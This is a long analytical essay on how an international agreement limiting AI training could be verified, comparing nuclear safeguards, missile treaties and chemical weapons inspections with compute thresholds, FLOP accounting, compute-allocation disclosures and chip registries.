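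Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take samples. In a store of 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a state that wanted 8 kg could empty four. Inspectors would then have to check 87 containers for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the empty ones. The state could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. A rough instrument would miss such a small loss, but inspectors with a sensitive one would need to check only five containers for the same chance of including one of the 80. Inspectors therefore make quick measurements of many containers and careful measurements of a few, as Baker describes. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent.

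Accounting works less well where the material is a liquid or a powder. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so they would be easier to count than plutonium.

All of this concerns declared material. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found its declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings that the inspectors did not visit, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. They later learned that in 1990 Iraq had also planned to seize the declared fuel and make a single bomb from it, but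 the war stopped the plan.

The system's designers knowingly left this gap. According to Baker, experts think that negotiators around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, and thought that few states could build a complete secret fuel cycle. Governments also saw short-notice inspections as an affront to their sovereignty. As a result, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria were all able to build secret facilities under the basic safeguards agreement without inspectors noticing.

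In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which states may sign on top of the basic agreement. Those that sign must report nuclear-related activities, such as making centrifuges, even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit those places at 24 hours' notice, and with some restrictions they can take environmental samples anywhere in the country. They still need to know where to look, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for this. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out. At all three they found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Other governments had more reason to believe the inspectors than they would have had to believe an intelligence agency making the same accusation alone.

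Baker judges the record favourably. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty, and none acquired them before leaving it. He knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. But he calls the protocol nearly untested, because only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. The protocol may have deterred cheating, or the states willing to sign it may have had little wish to cheat.

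Even with the wider powers of the Additional Protocol, inspectors take a long time to provide assurance. In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 137 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement in 2024. The agency could reach its full conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of them. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared activities.

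Events in Iran have since shown that armed conflict can also halt inspections. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work when the attacks began. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that declared material had gone missing. Iran replied, according to the IAEA (2026), that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards untenable. In February renewed conflict halted all inspections in the country. By June, the director general of the IAEA (2026) could report only one routine visit, to the power station at Bushehr, and none to any other declared facility, although the declared sites were the ones inspectors knew best. The precedent is uncomfortable for an AI agreement, because declarations would also give the locations of large data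 centres to governments that might one day want to attack them.

### Missiles

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, had no inspections because the Soviet Union feared espionage. Each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos. Later treaties added inspectors, who counted missiles and measured their length with simple tools. Baker notes that the inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for hidden sites to satellites and spies.

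New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, and they notified each other when items moved or changed status. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The visitors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it and showed the warheads under covers that hid their design. Giving false numbers was risky because the hosts didn't know in advance which missile the visitors would choose. The treaty's negotiators dropped the permanent monitoring at factory gates that an earlier treaty had allowed, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

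The United States and Russia had carried out more than 300 inspections under New START when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States declared Russia in breach of its duty to allow inspections, but they never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

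Another treaty, from 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own monitoring, accused Russia of secretly testing a missile within the banned range. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile, and the United States later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate in this case.

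### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Member states declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals in large amounts. Inspectors have routinely visited declared sites since 1997. They confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

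Again, the failures involved what states had not declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the inspectorate did not accept its declaration as complete, and investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to Syrian forces. In March 2018, about six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

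Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council vote against it within twelve hours. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has used its right to demand a challenge inspection of another, probably for reasons that have little to do with chemistry. The accuser has to act openly and may have to reveal how it learned of the site, while every member benefits if it is right. The host can shield unrelated secrets and keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, which may be long enough to move the evidence. If inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed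 and a guilty state would appear innocent. The accused could also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Governments have found it easier to raise doubts privately or ask for an investigation after an attack, and the longer the right goes unused, the more hostile its first use will look.

In Daley's version of an AI agreement, by contrast, the joint secretariat asks for access when records and chip inventories don't match, so no government has to make the first accusation. This would help with discrepancies at declared sites, but less with tips about undeclared ones, because a government would still have to supply the tip.

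The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not properly understand that programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes harder to resolve, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Drug companies also have good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from their processes.

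### Testing the instruments before the treaty

The network that monitors for nuclear tests has the best technical record in arms control verification. About 300 stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive traces. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reach different stations, much as they locate an earthquake. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Baker puts its verification budget at roughly $100 million in 2020, compared with about $150 million for the IAEA's verification work in 2022.

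It has done this although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Members therefore cannot yet send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. If the treaty entered into force, an inspection would need 30 votes in a council of 51, a much higher threshold than the one in the chemical convention.

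The network works well partly because scientists began designing it long before diplomats needed it. In 1963, a dispute over the number of inspections had helped keep underground tests out of an earlier ban. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. The group ran three worldwide trials. Its members exchanged basic measurements of seismic events in 1984 and full recordings in 1991, and in 1995 they began running a prototype of the whole system, with an international data centre near Washington. The treaty's negotiators adopted much of that system.

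Daley treats this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he warns that the group took twenty years and worked within an established arms-control system. For AI, he proposes that laboratories, chip makers, agencies and independent scientists run short cycles of tests to learn what a monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. He does not mention that earthquakes gave the seismologists a constant supply of test signals that no government considered secret. An AI trial would need a substitute, perhaps a training run staged on a rented cluster, in which one team falsifies some of the records and another tries to identify them.

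Governments agreed to the treaty after the Cold War ended, so it would be too much to say that the seismologists brought it about. But they had a working design ready by the time governments were willing to agree.

### Telling military from civilian use

The superpowers were able to limit missiles, but states could not agree on inspections for biology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology explain much of the difference. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are harder to tell apart. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see.

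Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so states needed intrusive inspections. They could tolerate them because the technology is little integrated with the rest of the military and economy, and a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks. Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships but widely used, and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s relied on each side's own intelligence. Arms control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. They place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology there, and the only agreement they find in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification.

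Vaynman and Volpe's most persuasive evidence comes from long-range missiles, which became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on these missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch pads, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to their first limits. Satellites had also improved, which could explain some of the change, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer distinction to differences between the rockets themselves.

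They are pessimistic about arms control for AI because they expect military systems to look like civilian ones, and states to refuse access to algorithms that could reveal much else. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, but accept that governments could then respond only after the harm was done. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, but they expect most of the excluded technologies to be highly integrated too, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

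The table compares AI chips with three things that states have tried to control.

| | Visibility | Civilian use | Producers | Can it be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fissile material** | Large plants are visible; small enrichment plants can be hidden | Narrow: mainly power and research | Roughly fifteen states | No; each kilogram must be produced |
| **Long-range missiles** | Silos and test flights are visible; mobile launchers less so | Narrow: space launch | About ten states | No; each missile must be built |
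| **Pathogens** | Microscopic, in ordinary-looking laboratories | Very wide: medicine, farming, food | Thousands of laboratories | Yes; a sample can be grown |
| **AI chips** | Single chips are easy to hide; large clusters need power and cooling | Very wide | A few designers and even fewer advanced factories | No, but a model trained on them can be |

AI chips have civilian uses, like pathogens, but are difficult to make, like missiles. A trained model is closer to a pathogen because its holder can copy it freely.

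The example agreement avoids part of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. Every training run above the threshold must be declared, whatever the model is for, so inspectors would not need to know whether its use is civilian or military. They would have to distinguish a large training run from other work on the same chips, which is a narrower technical question. But integration remains a serious obstacle, because a data centre that trains a declared model may also serve banks and intelligence agencies.

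### Counting chips

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with weapons. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they say that "count-and-cap" verification suits classes of weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, with no change in anything an inspector could count. States compete over computing time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and they claim that none of these can be inspected or capped. They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

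The example about the legal brief is correct and would defeat a treaty that tried to ban harmful uses by counting models, but it is a much weaker objection to a rule on training runs. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre accept that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that no treaty could ban all its military uses, but they note that industrial-age governments regulated submarines and poison gas without trying to regulate industry as a whole. Cold War governments worried about nuclear warheads, but their treaties often limited whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because missiles were easier to verify. Governments could likewise count chips and large training runs as a stand-in for what they fear.

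Counting chips need not be difficult. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing or fake, a random check of about 230 has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Lamberth and Scharre add that controls on chips can tolerate some leaks, because a cheat has to gather many chips. They see two main weaknesses. A state can change its software as soon as the inspectors leave, so inspectors cannot tell from a chip count alone what the chips are doing. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result. In image recognition, the requirement halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

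Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on keeping track of chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and chip-making tools, and call hardware the most visible of the industrial chokepoints. They also list leaks in these controls, including a case in Singapore where prosecutors charged three men with misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted chips were going. A government that could trace chips well enough to enforce export controls would have much of what it would need for an inventory under a treaty. But export controls need suppliers to cooperate, while a treaty needs China to agree to open its data centres, and Dodge and Hochberg's distrust of Chinese promises applies fully to that.

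In 2023, Baker made an early case for cautious optimism about verifying rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. For example, concern about revealing the location of data centres seemed manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To prepare, he argued, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments should set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand later.

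Both points have held up reasonably well, though neither preparation is complete. Daley, writing three years later, still considers it conjecture that monitoring can provide evidence of compliance without exposing secrets when the adversary is a state. History gives firmer support to starting small, since each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. But the IAEA gained its wider powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb, and governments then took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. An AI institution that waited for a similar scare before asking for the right to search undeclared sites might get it too late to warn anyone.

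## What a rule on training runs would measure

A chip inventory shows how much computing a country could do. A rule on training runs also needs a figure for how much compute each run used, a threshold at which duties begin, and a definition of where one run stops and the next starts. Daley left all three open in his example agreement. Negotiators like compute mainly because it can be quantified before a model exists. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, notes that it is technically feasible for outsiders to measure compute, for instance from a machine's speed, memory and the connections between its chips.

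### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model. Text enters training as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. Engineers therefore use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token, so only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion by mistake would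 give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above most thresholds.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. The ten thousand H100s in the earlier example, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. They could train the 400-billion-parameter model in 104 days.

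An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates can calculate a ceiling. At full utilisation the same site would perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so the inspector could rule out a run of 10^26 but could not tell whether the developer had passed 5 × 10^25. The model formula gives a more precise answer, but the developer supplies the parameters and tokens. The two counts are most useful together, because a developer who understates the size of its model has to explain what the chips did with the remaining time. (Checking the developer's records is a separate problem.)

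A treaty would also have to define how to count operations. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the rule counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could do twice as many before reaching the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that using less precise numbers would not lower the count. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction.

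### Where laws and proposals draw the line

In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, as did a 2023 federal order, since revoked, that required companies to report training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the European law nor the federal order came with an independent technical means of checking the compute that companies reported.

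Treaty proposals go further, and their figures differ by large factors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only four give a figure. These are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a "pause button" on AI development; the draft by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

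| Rule or proposal | Supervision begins (FLOP) | Prohibition begins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25: risk and security duties | None |
| **California and New York laws** | 10^26: publication and incident reports | None |
| ***Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*** | None given | 10^25 |
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10^22: report and approval before the run | 10^24 |
| ***A Narrow Path*** | 10^25: licence | 10^27 |
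| ***Keep the Future Human*** | 10^25: licence | 10^27 |

The 100-day run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger extra duties in Europe but none under the two American state laws. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence for it, and the other two plans would forbid it.

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit the speed of computing clusters. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 operations a second, at which a training run of 10^27 operations would take about 116 days. Miotti's is 10^19, at which the same run would take more than three years, so rivals would have far longer to notice and respond if a government used a permitted cluster to break the rule.

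The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest compute thresholds and has the most detailed procedure. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a government must report it to an international technical body, estimate its size and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The draft bans new training above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body may allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training.

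A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. States cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they can forbid large modifications by treaty.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they want to halt progress towards superintelligence altogether. The example agreement sets no ceiling, so a threshold that catches some harmless runs does less damage than it would in a ban. That is a reason to set the threshold lower than in a ban, as long as the secretariat can handle the declarations.

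### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is:

compute needed = original compute / *g*^*t*

The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
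| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops to a ninth after two years, or to one thirty-sixth if it falls sixfold each year. At the threefold rate, after only one year the cluster of ten thousand chips could train the model within 100 days, and a duty that began at 10^26 operations would no longer apply to that training run.

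The largest training runs grow about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More developers therefore cross a fixed threshold each year, and the secretariat receives more declarations. At the same time, models below the threshold become as capable as those it was meant to catch. According to the report, GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet scores higher on a range of tests.

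The rate of improvement is hard to pin down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, citing a study from 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about six, but with a range from one to fifty. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then split each model's capability into a part due to compute and a part due to better methods:

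capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since *k* averaged 0.168, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weak point in this estimate is *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate for only three families of models, all made by Meta, by comparing larger and smaller versions built with the same methods. Two families imply yearly efficiency gains of four and five times, and the third, LLaMA 3.1, implies twenty. The less capability extra compute adds, the more compute better methods must have saved to explain the observed progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to discard it. When they looked at the models with the most efficient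 methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine times a year, with a range of three to forty.

Other work points to the lower part of this range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate of about 3.5 times a year from the length of tasks that models can complete. That estimate includes improvements made after the main training phase, but its figure for the effect of compute comes from only two model families. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a single yearly rate makes sense. It attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer (a new type of network) and a better balance between model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the run. If this is right, small developers gain less each year than the averages suggest,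 and a treaty that held back the largest runs would also make its own threshold go out of date more slowly.

A reasonable working assumption for a negotiator is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three to six each year, though estimates vary too widely to treat that range as precise. If methods did not improve at all, a threshold would never need revising. If they improved fiftyfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, which sixteen H100s could supply in about a month.

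Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Their draft leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. To keep the same control over capabilities, that limit would have to fall to five chips after a year and to one or two after two years, and eventually home computers would matter too. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an earlier estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is normally a bad idea. This seems disproportionate for an agreement about declarations, and it would be much harder to verify than a count of operations. Without some such restriction, however, any compute threshold will eventually become outdated.

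### What the count of one run leaves out

A model's training begins with pre-training, in which it learns from a large body of text and other data. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, this phase accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute than they did then on later phases, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

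Reinforcement learning makes the count ambiguous, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from one takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 6 × 10^23. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three-quarters of the computation. The definition of a training run in the draft by Scher and colleagues includes reinforcement learning but leaves open whether rejected attempts count.

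Users can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation for each task. They can let it reason at greater length, or run it a hundred times and keep the best answer. For the same 100-billion-parameter model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 2 × 10^18, which is ten thousand times as much but one five-millionth of the European threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the compute rules it compares, including the AI Act, impose no duties for such use. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, performed close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests when it appeared in January 2025. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

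A rule on training runs would also miss the benefit of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and gets part of the benefit of the earlier run at a fraction of the cost. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without the advantages of coming second. Those advantages also include published ideas and stolen secrets, so distillation accounts for only part of the difference.

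Finally, developers can divide the work. Four firms that each perform 9 × 10^24 operations on the same model, one after another, would together perform 3.6 × 10^25, though none would pass 10^25 alone. They could do so innocently, since companies routinely adapt models that others have released. A single firm might spread one run over data centres in different countries, whose operators would each see only their own part.

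### Repairs

The obvious way to keep a threshold from becoming outdated is to revise it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's figure without a new law, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which the governing states would have to approve it.

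States could instead agree on a timetable in advance to avoid renegotiating each time. If progress were threefold a year, the threshold would fall by a power of ten roughly every two years, which would keep it at the round numbers negotiators most easily agree on. But if the timetable assumed threefold progress and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years and eight times too high after three. A falling threshold also covers smaller developers and sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as a result, the search for hidden computing would be the first part of a treaty to fail, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

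When developers split or repeat training runs, a rule has to add up the compute used in related work. European law already counts a model's cumulative training compute, and California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is harder to decide how much of the work behind a distilled model to include. If a teacher model with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens for the distillation, counting the compute used to generate them would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the new model's total. Counting the teacher's own training might add 10^26 FLOP or more, which would put every small company that distilled a leading model over the threshold. Counting the generated data but not the teacher's training seems more workable, though it captures only a small part of what the new model inherits. It would still require companies to share records when the teacher belongs to someone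 else.

A third repair is to test what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the compute figure is available earlier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers this the main reason laws use compute, since it identifies possibly dangerous models in advance, if imperfectly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as a first filter that selects models for closer evaluation. In the example agreement, a declaration could start a series of tests on intermediate versions of the model, so that governments would learn of a worrying ability before the run ended. Tests could also cover small models that show unusual ability, but somebody would first have to notice these models, since their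 developers would not have declared them.

### Reporting how companies divide their chips

A rule about large runs also does not cover most of the research that makes those runs better, because developers test ideas in many smaller experiments, each far below any threshold. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule that only delays large runs would leave a "software overhang". Researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay, and the next permitted run would bring a sudden jump in capability. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

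Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, an American research group, wants companies to report regularly how they use all their computing, and outside auditors to check the reports. He sees this as a first step towards slowing AI development. The group's earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, included a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their chips to run existing models. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed incentives to move computing away from risky automated research once it passes a set threshold. Either policy would require figures on how companies divide their chips among different uses.

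*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a procedure in which each company would first log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. Logs of research jobs would also include the code and data. Logs of customers' requests would include the model and the number of tokens, and the company would keep the conversation unless its contract with the customer required it to store nothing.

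In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how many chips stood idle. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that could make models more capable and those that could not. The first group includes experiments on better algorithms, the preparation of training data, and the training itself. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work.

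The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the shares, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, thirty projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry penalties. They would first place the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's law requires, and later move them to financial statements or a dedicated regulation. An independent auditor would verify the disclosure in the fourth step.

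The example company uses 64 per cent of its computing for research that improves capabilities and another 2 per cent for customer requests that it later trains on, so 66 per cent counts towards capabilities. Safety and other research uses 4 per cent, and programs that watch for misuse use another 4 per cent. Ordinary customer service uses 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. If the company slowed down, the share for capabilities would fall to 20 per cent and the share for customer service would rise to 51 per cent.

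Such a limit covers small experiments, reinforcement learning and data generation together, so it closes several of the gaps left by measuring a single run. But because it is set as a share of the company's chips, the amount of research it allows grows as the company adds more. Once the company owned 3.3 times as many chips, 20 per cent of them would do as much research as 66 per cent had done before. A limit meant to last more than a year or so would also need an absolute figure.

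Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. If that figure refers to a company's total computing, a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 60,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 60,000 would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, twice the threshold in the American state laws. The plutonium plant posed a similar problem, because its margin of error was equivalent to ten bombs. Such disclosures could supplement a duty to declare large runs but could not replace it.

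Dean and Larsen also warn that executives might lie, or that staff might hide work from executives. A company could also satisfy the rule on paper while defeating its purpose, by doing research on computers outside its log or by describing capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that capability research is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. Lifland rates his confidence in the case for disclosures as "Medium". He divides the auditors' work into confirming that the computing they can see matches the company's account and confirming that there is no computing they cannot see.

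Both tasks would be harder between states. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme for companies, whose auditors could rely on courts and on employees willing to report misconduct. A government might class a military project as safety research, or leave its own clusters out of the accounts. The number of operations in a training run is harder to dispute, so it is probably the better figure for a first agreement, even though it describes less of what developers do.

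## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

Counting operations works only for training runs that inspectors know about. A government could follow the example agreement at its declared data centres while carrying out a secret run on chips it never reported. To detect this, inspectors can follow every chip from the factory and ask where any missing ones went, or search for the buildings that hold them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose doing both but expect following the chips to work better. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and several can work together as one, whereas the chips come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders can watch.

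### Accounting for chips

A shared registry would start at the factory, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the newest chips require lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Inspectors at each plant would compare the serial numbers of finished chips with the plant's output, and the registry would record each chip's owner and location. When a chip changed hands, buyer and seller would both report the transfer, so a sale that only one of them reported would stand out. An owner who retired a chip would have to hand it over or destroy it in front of a witness, because otherwise owners could remove working chips from the registry by reporting them as broken.

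Inspectors would also make spot counts at data centres. They would pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips, which would reveal any that are missing. They would also read serial numbers from chips in the racks and look them up, which would reveal any that were never registered. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical counts immediately if the inspected state admits inspectors, with security cameras to confirm that the chips stay in place.

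The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips as fast as the H100, and inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of them. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, the missing chips could perform, in 100 days:

100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than three times the threshold in the American state laws. The table shows how many missing chips would be enough for a smaller secret run.

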